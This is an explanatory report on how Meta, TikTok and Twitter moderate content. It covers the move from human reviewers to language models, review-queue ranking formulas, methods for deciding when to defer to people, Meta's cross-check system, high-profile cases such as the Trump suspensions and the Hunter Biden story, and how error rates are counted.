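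Meta shifted quickly from human reviewers to language models. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same report, gives 2025 as the date for reaching half. The later date is more plausible because Meta was still describing the new systems as experiments in March 2026.

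The half refers to review requests, which would otherwise go to a person. Classifiers and matching already made most of Meta's decisions before then. Language models have automated some of the work that platforms used to leave to people because software wasn't good enough.

Meta told the *Financial Times* that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The 13% drop is much smaller than the 60% reduction in mistakes on sexual solicitation, so the examples Meta chose in March were probably among its best.

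Cost may be another motive. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), people familiar with the plans said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and cited quality as its reason.

### What Meta's staff say

Some Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the models often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that "skeleton teams" now handle the remaining work and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee said that deep cuts to the reviewers who make nuanced decisions were bound to cause mistakes. Insiders had already told the *Financial Times* that the rollout was too fast and lacked oversight, and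 that the company had too few ways to measure performance.

Meta rejected the criticism. It repeated the figures of 13% and 10%, said they were the average results of its latest tests, and noted that users can appeal.

Neither side has offered evidence that outsiders can check. Meta's figures come from its own tests, and the employees gave impressions without numbers. Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide large differences. For example, if the models make 20% fewer mistakes than people in languages that account for 90% of review requests, and 50% more in the other languages, they make 13% fewer overall, assuming people make mistakes equally often in both groups. Staff who work in the other languages would still see a clear decline. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results for each language and type of violation.

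The complaint about languages fits the test by Tonneau and colleagues, where results were also worst in non-European languages. That test did not include Meta's models, which may perform better.

Other recent mistakes are weaker evidence against language models. Wallace describes wrongful restrictions during the autumn 2026 election campaigns in Brazil and the United States. For example, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes on 17 October, during a national day of action. It first blamed an unusually high rate of posting and sharing, and then its network security systems. Platforms used this kind of behavioural signal long before language models.

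### One model, many copies

Thousands of human reviewers make different mistakes, and one may misread a joke that another would understand. A language model that replaces them is likely to misread the same kind of joke every time, because every copy has the same training and the same prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier research on this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture. If institutions all use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated, and they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

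Appeals correct fewer mistakes when the same language model makes both decisions. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes 10% of innocent posts, and every removal is appealed to a second reviewer with the same error rate. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of innocent posts stay down. If the same model decides both times from the same prompt and information, nearly all of the 10% stay down. Human reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they share instructions and training. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who had wrongly lost their accounts often could appeal only to more AI, despite Meta's promise that people make the final decision.

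Using a different model for appeals could help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. This disagreement also makes replacing a model risky. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Even if the two are equally accurate on average, some posts that were acceptable under one will be violations under the other, although the rules haven't changed.

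Several platforms could also make the same mistakes if they use the same model and the same policy text. OpenAI now offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers alongside its downloadable models (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). These save small companies a lot of work, but a gap in one would affect every service that copies it.

Meta trained its models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, heise reported. These cases are useful because they include many difficult posts. But they leave out mistakes that users didn't appeal, sometimes because they didn't know how. The models can also pick up habits that reviewers shared, such as misreading a dialect. And as models take over more of the queue, later models have fewer new human decisions to learn from when slang or rules change.

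Using language models to produce the training labels would not remove this problem. Kath and colleagues report a study in which some language models tended to label too few posts as abusive, while others, trained with human feedback to be cautious, labelled too many. The direction of the error was consistent across datasets and prompts, so more labels from the same model would not average it out.

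### The Oversight Board's work on principles

The Oversight Board responded to Meta's announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote that the new systems could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare reviewers some of the worst material. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that it may be biased, invent facts or fail to keep up with a crisis. They asked Meta to run regular audits based on actual performance and to publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones.

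In October 2026 the Oversight Board began research towards industry-wide principles for using large language models in content moderation. According to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the work will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system. The board invited public comment on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how to test and audit the systems, and what users should be told about decisions that affect them.

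The planned report will give all companies non-binding guidance. The board's access to Meta's system may let it check some of the claims that Meta and its employees dispute, but confidentiality could limit how much of the evidence it can publish.

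## What do human reviewers still do, and who decides what they see?

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely by Meta engineers, reports that about 15,000 reviewers checked just over two million items a day for Meta at the end of 2021. Facebook users were publishing about two billion posts a day by 2023, so if the number of reviews had not changed much, reviewers saw roughly one post in a thousand. Software selects those posts, puts them in order and gives the next one to whichever reviewer is free. Staff control this process mainly through the formulas they write for the software.

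### What reviewers do

Reviewers decide on flagged posts, user reports and appeals. They also do a good deal of work to support the automated systems, mainly labelling posts for training and checking samples of automated decisions. King and Gotimer wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams would spend more time on appeals and on training and measuring the automated systems. Labelling and checking leave reviewers less time for flagged posts.

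People also have to recognise new kinds of abuse. After the European football championship final in 2021, users attacked Black players with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Retraining the existing models would have taken too long, so Meta's staff built a detector for posts that combined those emojis with talk of football. Reviewers' decisions on the posts it flagged then showed how reliable it was.

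### How software orders the queue

Facebook's staff call each review task a job. A user report or a classifier's flag creates one, and a report about a whole page may create many, one for each post. Software sorts the jobs into queues by features such as language and suspected violation. When a reviewer becomes free, the software picks a group of queues, then a queue that matches the reviewer's skills, and then the top job, according to *QUEST*, the Facebook paper on simulating review queues.

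Facebook's ranking by spread, severity and likelihood of violation starts from a formula for the value of removing a violating post, which Avadhanula and colleagues give as:

value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Nobody knows the true severity until a reviewer has looked, so the software estimates it. In this invented example, the estimate is the probability of a violation times a severity score from 1 to 30, and the constant is 1,000 views.

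| Post | Probability of violation | Severity | Predicted views | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a comment | 93% | 1 | 600 | 1,488 |
| Video promoting a fake cancer cure | 40% | 5 | 50,000 | 102,000 |
| Threat against a named schoolgirl | 60% | 30 | 20 | 18,360 |

The insult is the most certain violation, but it comes last. The video comes first, although it probably breaks no rule, because so many people are about to see it. Without the constant, the threat to the schoolgirl would score 360 and the insult 558, so the reviewer would reach the threat last.

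The order also depends on how long each review takes. *QUEST* describes a measure that weighs the harm a review prevents against the time it takes. If the video takes ten minutes to check and the threat takes one, the video scores 10,200 points per minute and the threat 18,360, so the threat moves to the top.

Meta's system also ranks posts by how quickly their value is changing. A post that will get 10,000 views in the next hour should come before an equally severe one that will get 50,000 over the next month, because delaying its review by an hour would allow far more views.

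Staff can also favour certain topics. One formula in *QUEST* multiplies a post's predicted views if the post is likely to concern politics, health or COVID-19. With a weight of 4, a post with a 50% chance of being about health counts as having twice its predicted views. In simulations, a weight of about 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics, with a modest loss of overall coverage. Reviewers get the next post without seeing this calculation.

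Reddit's volunteer moderators have more freedom. They work from a shared list and choose their own order, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). Some start with posts that users reported, others clear the quick cases first, and some care only about emptying the list.

### Posts that nobody reaches

At Meta, a flagged post that no one has reviewed stays up unless software has already removed it. A reviewer may get to it later if the queue shortens or the post starts to spread, but most posts lose their audience and fall behind newer ones in priority. King and Gotimer acknowledged that teams would be less likely to review reports of minor violations that few people see. Someone who reports a cruel comment with 40 views may therefore never get a human decision.

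A platform can instead hide a video until someone reviews it. The fictional platform does this with videos like the prop maker's if the account has a recent strike. A shortage of reviewers then keeps innocent posts hidden, whereas it leaves violations up if posts stay visible until review.

Strict ranking can also leave whole queues unattended, because reviewers who could work on them may always be sent to more important ones. One remedy is to add points to a job's priority for every hour it waits. Another is to reserve a share of reviewers' time, for instance 40%, for the less important queues. In Facebook's simulations, strict ranking prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, and reserving time did better when there were more of them.

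Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much engagement with hateful tweets human review could prevent. Their system ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement, with three people checking each tweet at 100 tweets an hour. With the staffing that Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented only 24.5% of that engagement, on average across six languages. The share was much higher for English, French and German than for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which were practically unmoderated. A high level of protection would take roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

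The team estimated that preventing 80% of the exposure would cost 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. They used a single day's tweets and assumed that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears. But they also assumed three checks per tweet, which is probably more than platforms use and would make the estimates too high.

### Learning which scores to trust

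A ranking is only as good as the scores behind it, and the scores from Meta's many models were neither comparable with one another nor equally reliable over time. Avadhanula and colleagues treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler has to learn which machine pays best while already spending money on them. Meta's system learns which models to trust while already using them to direct reviewers:

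1. Collect all the models' scores for a post.
2. Divide each model's scores into ranges, and multiply each score by a number based on what reviewers found in earlier posts in that range.
3. Add a bonus if reviewers have checked few such posts, so that the system learns more about them.
4. Take the highest adjusted score as the post's predicted severity, and combine it with predicted views to rank the post.
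5. After the review, use the reviewer's decision to update the numbers.

Suppose one model scored three posts at 0.8, and reviewers rated their severity 0, 4 and 4. The multiplier is then 3.33, so the next post with a score of 0.8 gets a predicted severity of 2.67, the average of the three ratings, plus the bonus. Meta updated these numbers every five minutes and gave older decisions less weight.

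In an August 2021 test, the method increased the total value of the reviewed posts by 13% over Meta's previous system, with the same number of reviewers. The old system would have needed about 780,000 more review hours a year to match it, or roughly 390 people working 2,000 hours each. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%.

### When the queue is full

Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. To predict them, *QUEST* replays past work in a simulation:

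1. Load records of past jobs, including when they arrived, how long the reviews took, what reviewers decided and how views grew.
2. Add the reviewers' working hours and skills.
3. Replay the jobs, with each simulated reviewer taking the top job they are able to handle.
4. Change one thing, such as the number of reviewers, and compare the results.

In one example, the team considered moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. The reviewers' total hours stayed the same, but the share of time they spent on jobs rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait rose from about three minutes to more than 22 minutes.

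Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that fixed thresholds ignore this. If software always sends posts with scores between 0.60 and 0.95 to people, the queue overflows on a busy day, while on a quiet day reviewers are idle and software makes mistakes they could have caught. Their method takes the queue into account:

1. Estimate the expected harm of leaving up a post of a given type and of removing it, and provisionally choose the less harmful option.
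2. Calculate how much harm that choice would still do, on average, over the time people are likely to view the post.
3. Multiply this by a fixed weight, and send the post for review only if the result is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting.
4. When a reviewer is free, take a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

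If the weighted harm for a type of post is 12, the software sends those posts to reviewers while 12 or fewer are waiting, and decides the rest itself. A type of post that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful can deserve more attention than one that is always slightly doubtful, so the posts most worth reviewing may not be those closest to the threshold.

The method also reserves some reviews for learning. The software gets feedback only when a person checks a post, so it can keep misjudging a type of post indefinitely if none reach reviewers. In one simulation, 95% of posts of a certain type were harmful, but a version without reserved reviews never sent them to a person and kept misclassifying them. The full method keeps at most one such learning case in the queue at a time. In another simulation, with a fluctuating number of reviewers, taking the queue into account worked far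 better than five simpler rules. Both simulations assume that reviewers always decide correctly.

Newer work extends the idea to language models, which now handle part of the review queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected penalty for accepting a model's answer with the penalty for adding another case to the queue. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points and the model is right 90% of the time at a given level of confidence. Accepting its answer then carries a penalty of 1 point on average. If the queue is short and the penalty for a review is 0.5, the case goes to a person, but if the queue is long and the penalty is 2, the model's answer stands. Whether a post gets a human review can therefore depend on when it arrives. The system starts by assuming that the model is less accurate than it seems, so it asks for more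 reviews until it has enough evidence. The researchers tested this on mathematical and medical questions, not on moderation.

Wang and Rachev's *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also considers software that suddenly becomes less reliable, for example because users have adopted new slang. In its mathematical model, the best policy sends more cases to people when the software gets worse and fewer when the queue grows. A war or an election can make the software worse and the queue longer at the same time. When volume and unreliability are too high together, no policy can maintain the standard without an endlessly growing queue, and only more reviewers or better software would help.

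### Predicting when a model is wrong

These methods depend on estimating how likely the software is to be wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study led by the advertising technology company Zefr, Bachar, Levi and colleagues trained a second, much simpler model to do this. The language model can answer "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the policy is unclear". The second model uses the probabilities behind that answer and the language model's stated confidence, and sends the case to a person if an error seems likely enough. Cases without enough evidence go to senior reviewers, and cases where the policy is unclear go to the people who write the rules.

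The team tested this on text posts with GPT-4o-mini and counted the costs of both reviews and undetected mistakes:

| Method | Cases sent to people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the language model | 0 | $127 |
| Best simple confidence rule | 331 | $132 |
| Second model | 148 | $38 |

The simple rule cost more than having no reviewers because it sent people so many decisions that were already correct. The second model cut the cost by 71%. On short videos in 12 languages, the saving was 41% for GPT-4o-mini but zero for some other language models. The result also depends on assuming that a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake. If mistakes were much more expensive, a platform would want far more reviews.

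*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) instead uses disagreement among several copies of a language model as a signal. Each copy judges a post from a different perspective, and the software compares their verdicts and reasons. This was better than the usual measures of uncertainty at identifying posts that human annotators disagreed about. It has not yet been tested with working reviewers, so it is unclear whether the method would improve their decisions or save them time.

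### What the work is like

A review can take from a few seconds to many minutes. Meta's figures for 2021 work out to about 190 items per reviewer per shift, assuming everyone worked five days a week. Over six hours, that is roughly two minutes per item, four times the 30 seconds assumed in the estimate at the start. Reviewers mostly get posts that are difficult for software, so they cannot review them as quickly as random uploads.

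Many reviewers follow a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to a label. For the prop maker's video, the questions might be, in order, whether it shows a firearm, whether the firearm is real, and whether someone is offering it for sale. This makes decisions more consistent, but reviewers may have to apply a label they think is absurd.

Software also monitors the reviewers. Facebook estimated their productive time partly from gaps in mouse and keyboard activity, and built a statistical system that estimates how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. Managers may also set accuracy targets, but small samples make it hard to tell whether a reviewer has met them. If the target is 95% and an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, three mistakes are enough to miss it. A reviewer who is right 96% of the time would make at least that many in about one week in three.

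The material can cause reviewers lasting harm. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, said she saw pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Ranking by severity puts the worst posts at the front of the queue. Hash matching and image blurring spare reviewers some of this material.

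Because many reviewers work for contractors, a platform can end a contract without dismissing anyone itself. Reviewers' pay varies widely. According to a 2019 news report that Tonneau and colleagues cite, Facebook set minimum wages for its American contract moderators at $18 to $22 an hour, depending on the city.

### Fewer moderators, more users

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. That was 64 more than in the previous half-year, but TikTok's EU users also increased by nine million to 189 million, so the number of users per moderator rose from about 49,000 to 50,600.

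TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Human moderators reviewed the other removals, about 34,000 a day, or nine per moderator. Moderators review many more posts than that, because they also check posts that turn out to be acceptable.

The cuts have continued in several countries. In August 2025 TikTok announced that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. In July 2026 it cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, the second year running of such cuts, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that about 300 workers there were to leave, even after the company created 320 new posts. The redundancy offer included a month's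 pay for each year of service. Weeks later TikTok announced plans for further layoffs in Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

TikTok points out that software already does more than 97% of its removals, and a spokesperson told Fletcher (2026), in *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, that the restructuring would create new roles. A smaller team could review the remaining cases just as well if software now settles cases that once needed a person, but the remaining cases tend to be harder and slower to review, so the workload falls by less than the number of cases. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, by the Mediapart journalist Israel (2026), describes cuts at both companies and reports that some of the work has moved elsewhere. The drop in European staff therefore doesn't directly measure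 how much software has replaced people.

Some of the workers have gone to court. Moderators dismissed in London accused TikTok in December 2025 of cutting their jobs to stop them forming a union, which the company denied. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, sued both companies and asked the court in September 2026 to cancel the layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). FIST called the layoffs retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. More than half of the laid-off workers had already begun legal action, claiming that their pay depended on their language and origin.

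## Which decisions do people make one by one?

Most reviewers spend a minute or two on a post and apply instructions that someone else wrote. A far smaller group of employees can weigh the circumstances of a single case, consult lawyers and make exceptions. Their cases often involve presidents, celebrities and newspapers, so these cases make up much of what the public hears about moderation. At Meta, only about 0.01% of the content marked for enforcement reached such employees through the company's system for prominent accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* from December 2022.

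Staff also write rules and agree to government demands. Software can then apply one of these decisions to millions of posts.

### How a case moves up

Escalation means passing a case from routine handling to specialist staff who decide it individually. Meta's path for prominent accounts is the best documented and has up to five steps:

1. Software or an ordinary reviewer marks a post as a violation.
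2. A regional team that knows the language and the country checks it.
3. Policy specialists, known as the Early Response Team, check it again and consider exceptions.
4. The specialists consult subject experts and the company's public policy, communications and legal staff.
5. Senior executives decide.

If anyone along the way finds that the post complies with the rules, the process stops and the post stays up.

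The specialists can apply rules that ordinary reviewers can't. Meta reserves some judgements for them, such as whether a post threatens police officers, because the answer depends on context. They can also leave up a post that breaks a rule if it is newsworthy, or if it breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose. But when the board examined their work, the specialists lacked regional and language expertise and relied on the regional staff for translations and background.

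Meta told the board that it decides whether to send a case to its top leaders by considering legal liability, urgency, geopolitical effects, disagreement between its teams and the risk that a country will block the service. In rare cases, when the legal or safety risks are serious or there is very little time, the specialists can go straight to global leadership. Bad publicity also matters. Meta graded accounts partly by the seniority of the executive who would have to deal with a mistake, and the highest grade meant that a complaint might reach the chief executive.

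Government demands go to a separate team, which can act immediately even if the account is on a list for extra review. Possible crimes against children also have their own process. Meta states that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Over two million concerned shared images and videos of abuse, which hash matching can often identify. More than 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, including cases where a child appeared to be in imminent danger. At about 28,000 reports a day, senior specialists could not examine each one, so even most reports of possible crimes must depend on routine procedures.

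### Cross-check

In 2013, Facebook introduced the system it now calls cross-check, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Staff listed accounts for which a wrongful removal would be especially damaging, such as those of politicians, journalists, human rights groups and important advertisers. When software or a reviewer marked a listed account's post as a violation, the post went into a queue for another check.

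If the prop maker's video had scored high enough for removal, the software would have taken it down at once, and he would have had to appeal. If a film star on the list had posted the same clip, it would have stayed up until someone reviewed it, and the reviewer would probably have noticed that the pistol was a replica.

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* described the system using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The list included 5.8 million users, and staff could add people for being "newsworthy" or "PR risky", according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Allows Some High-Profile Users To Break Rules*. The company had exempted some users from enforcement altogether, and for others the extra review often never took place. Listed users could avoid a penalty by editing or deleting a violating post within 24 hours. Some employees had called the exemptions "not publicly defensible".

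The best-known example involved the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who reportedly posted intimate images of another person without their consent. The post stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

The leak also damaged the company's relations with the Oversight Board, which had asked about special treatment when it examined Donald Trump's suspension. The board concluded that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". The company asked the board for advice on the system. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) defended the programme as a second check on decisions where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as removing the work of journalists in war zones.

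Meta said in October 2021 that about 660,000 users, pages and other entities were on lists that required extra review. That is far below the *Journal*'s figure, but the two counts may not cover the same lists.

### What the Oversight Board found

When the board reported in December 2022, cross-check still guaranteed reviews for listed accounts. Meta had also added a ranking system that could select any user's post for review, based on factors such as the topic, the expected audience and the likelihood of a mistake.

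| | Accounts on a list | Posts chosen by the ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| While the post waits | Stays up | Stays up |
| If nobody reviews it | Stays up until someone does | Original decision takes effect after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts found acceptable | 30–90%, depending on the period | About 70–80% |

Decisions about listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One post waited 222 days. Meta told the board that most views come when a post is new, so a violation could reach most of its audience before anyone removed it. The company said it preferred to leave up too much from these accounts, partly because of the "perception of censorship".

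The figures support some of Meta's case for the system. At least 30% of the flagged posts turn out to be acceptable, so removing them all immediately would silence many people who had done nothing wrong. Meta's examples included journalists whose reports on armed groups were removed as support for terrorism, and people who had shared hateful messages to condemn them. Wrongly removing a post from an account with millions of followers also keeps many people from seeing it.

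But the same figures show how much ordinary users could gain from a second check. If the ranking system selected 1,000 posts that nobody had time to review, and 70% of them were acceptable, 700 acceptable posts would come down. The true number might be lower, because reviewers took the highest-ranked posts first. Regional teams gave priority to listed accounts. The board concluded that cross-check served business interests more directly than human rights, and that Meta could not show whether the system made decisions more accurate. Meta cited privacy law in refusing to disclose who was on the list, but the board believed it could have disclosed more.

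The board noted that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even a hypothetical 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. In late 2021 cross-check handled only several thousand cases a day. Even if every one of those reviews had prevented a mistake, that would have been less than 1% of the million.

### What has changed since

Meta has changed cross-check but kept the lists. It had already limited who could add names and introduced yearly audits. Of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations, it accepted 11 in full and 15 in part, rejected five and left one under consideration. It agreed to clear the backlog, to use reviewers who speak the relevant language wherever possible, and to continue hiding or removing the most severe violations before the extra review.

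Meta refused to label listed accounts publicly or let users apply for a place on the list, saying that labels would attract attackers and applications would invite people to game the system. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts received while they waited for review, which would have been the most direct measure of the harm caused by the delays.

In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. In March 2025 its staff asked the Oversight Board how to extend cross-check to more users, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). Meta then invested more in Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a case to additional reviewers and follows the majority. The number of reviewers depends on factors such as views and potential harm, so an unknown user's post can also get several reviews.

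### Suspending a president

At 16:21 on 6 January 2021, while rioters were inside the US Capitol, Donald Trump posted a video on Facebook and Instagram. He asked the rioters to go home peacefully, but also told them "We love you. You're very special" and repeated his false claim that the election had been stolen. Facebook removed the video at 17:41. At 18:07, Trump posted a written statement calling the rioters' side "great patriots". Facebook removed it eight minutes later and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day, after reviewing his posts, his statements elsewhere and the severity of the violence, the company extended the block indefinitely.

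Facebook had treated Trump leniently before it suspended him. According to the Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, it had removed five earlier posts from his page but recorded only one strike and never restricted the account. Software or reviewers had marked another 20 of his posts as violations before staff decided they were acceptable. Facebook said its rules were no looser for politicians, but it sent posts from prominent accounts for extra review.

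In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump because he had a very large audience and had praised people taking part in violence while it was under way. But it objected to the indefinite penalty, which did not exist in Facebook's published rules, and gave the company six months to choose a proper one. It also accused Facebook of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the board.

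Twitter went further and banned Trump permanently. It had first suspended him for 12 hours over a video (Arbel, 2021, *Twitter permanently bans Donald Trump due to risk of inciting violence*, Associated Press). On 8 January, with his account restored, he posted two more tweets. One promised his voters a "GIANT VOICE long into the future", and the other announced that he would not attend Joe Biden's inauguration. Neither contained a threat, and a text classifier would have been unlikely to flag them. Twitter (2021) explained that its staff banned him because they decided that the tweets glorified violence, after considering the recent violence, Trump's pattern of behaviour and how other people were interpreting the tweets.

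Supporters of the bans can argue that the danger at the time justified them. Twitter had warned Trump two days earlier that further violations could lead to a permanent ban, and waiting for an explicit call to violence might have meant acting too late. His defenders can answer that a private company silenced an elected president over two tweets that were harmless on their face, and that Facebook invented a penalty for his case. Others complained that Twitter should have acted sooner. Fortune (2023) reported that Anika Collier Navaroli, who had worked on Twitter's moderation team, testified that the company gave Trump preferential treatment until it banned him. Discretion allowed Twitter to be lenient with him at first and then suddenly severe.

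### Blocking the Hunter Biden story

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story about material said to come from the laptop of Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter blocked the article and froze the newspaper's account under a 2018 rule against sharing hacked material. Twitter narrowed the rule after an outcry, but told the *Post* that it still had to delete its original tweets, according to JURIST's *Former Twitter employees deny government involvement* (2023). The newspaper refused, and after two weeks Twitter made an exception and lifted the freeze.

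Staff disagreed from the start about whether the rule applied. Reason (2022) reported that Brandon Borrman, the head of communications, asked whether the company could "truthfully claim that this is part of the policy". Jim Baker, a senior lawyer, favoured caution until there was evidence that the material had not come from a hack. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, wrote in a message that the story was not "clearly violative" of the rule, according to Nightingale's *Former Twitter exec Yoel Roth ADMITS Hunter Biden laptop story*. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, did not know about the block at first and later disavowed it.

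Roth admitted the mistake but defended the caution behind it. He told Congress in 2023 that the right response to a suspected foreign cyberattack on an election was not obvious, and that Twitter had wanted to avoid "repeating the mistakes of 2016", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Dozens of former intelligence officials also thought at the time that the story looked like a Russian operation.

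Critics have a strong case against the decision itself. Twitter restricted a major newspaper's reporting on a candidate's family shortly before an election, under a rule that its own staff doubted, and without proof of a hack. The company also knew the risk. One warning came from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, who told Twitter that the ban was causing a huge backlash over free speech, according to Fortune (2022).

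### What the Twitter Files did and did not show

In December 2022, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails about the block, the first instalment of what became known as the Twitter Files. The emails showed that staff had doubts and that Joe Biden's campaign had asked the company to review particular tweets. A Twitter employee answered one list with "Handled these". Taibbi argued that Democrats had more ways to complain because most of Twitter's staff leaned Democratic, and that this slanted the company's decisions. But according to The Dispatch's *Understanding the 'Twitter Files'*, some of the tweets on the campaign's list apparently contained nude photographs of Hunter Biden, which Taibbi didn't mention. Twitter's compliance with that request was therefore weak evidence of political bias.

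The emails did not show that the government had ordered the block. Musk claimed that Twitter had acted "under orders from the government", FBC News reported, but Taibbi wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop story. Several of his sources did remember a general warning from federal law enforcement about possible foreign hacks, according to ProMarket's *What's actually in the Twitter Files?* (2023).

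Republicans on the House Oversight Committee maintained that Twitter had coordinated extensively with the FBI. Baker testified that he knew of no unlawful collusion with, or direction from, any agency or campaign, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From House Hearing on Twitter's Suppression of Hunter Biden Laptop*. Neither the testimony nor the published emails are conclusive, because the former executives had an interest in denying pressure and journalists chose which emails to publish. The evidence better fits the narrower criticism that general warnings about foreign hacks may have led staff to suspect one here, and that they acted on that suspicion without an order.

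The emails about the laptop story also concern an unusual decision by senior staff. They are little help in explaining why software removed an ordinary user's post, although the affair gave many users a reason to suspect political bias.

### One decision, millions of posts

Twitter's staff argued over a single article, but the decision applied to everyone who tried to share it. A decision about a government demand can also apply to many users. When an authority reports a post to Meta, staff first check it against the company's own rules. Meta removes the post everywhere if it breaks those rules, and may block it only where the local law applies if it breaks only that law. By the end of 2025, Meta was notifying nearly all users whose posts it restricted under local law, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

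Most blocks under local law do not start with a report about a particular post. Indonesia accounted for practically all of the 27 million items that Meta restricted in the second half of 2025, and most were gambling content that Meta had to find and block proactively, according to Meta's *Indonesia*. Only about 24,000 items, or about 130 a day, followed reports from the country's communications ministry, compared with almost 147,000 a day in total.

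No official or court examines most of the posts blocked in Indonesia. The government can fairly argue that reporting gambling posts one by one would be hopeless when so many appear each day. But if 1% of the blocks were wrong, that would be about 270,000 items in six months.

Governments may also ask platforms to change their software. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust Threads' algorithms, according to Meta's *Case studies*. Such a change could affect future posts.

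Meta also makes similarly broad decisions itself. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose far-left movement, if they also contained signs of a threat. Meta's staff chose that combination, and its systems have to find the posts that fit it.

Staff also write exemptions, which Meta calls technical corrections. For example, a respected news publisher may post so often that a spam classifier keeps flagging it. Staff can then exempt the publisher from that kind of enforcement, while Meta's other rules still apply. In 2022, software applied such exemptions about a thousand times a day.

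## How often is automated enforcement wrong?

Published error figures can seem to contradict each other, mainly because companies divide by different totals and check different samples. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and also that about one removal in ten was a mistake. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU were correct, but it restores nearly 5% of the videos it removes worldwide. Every figure also depends on people rechecking some of the decisions, because software cannot count its own mistakes.

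### Checking a sample

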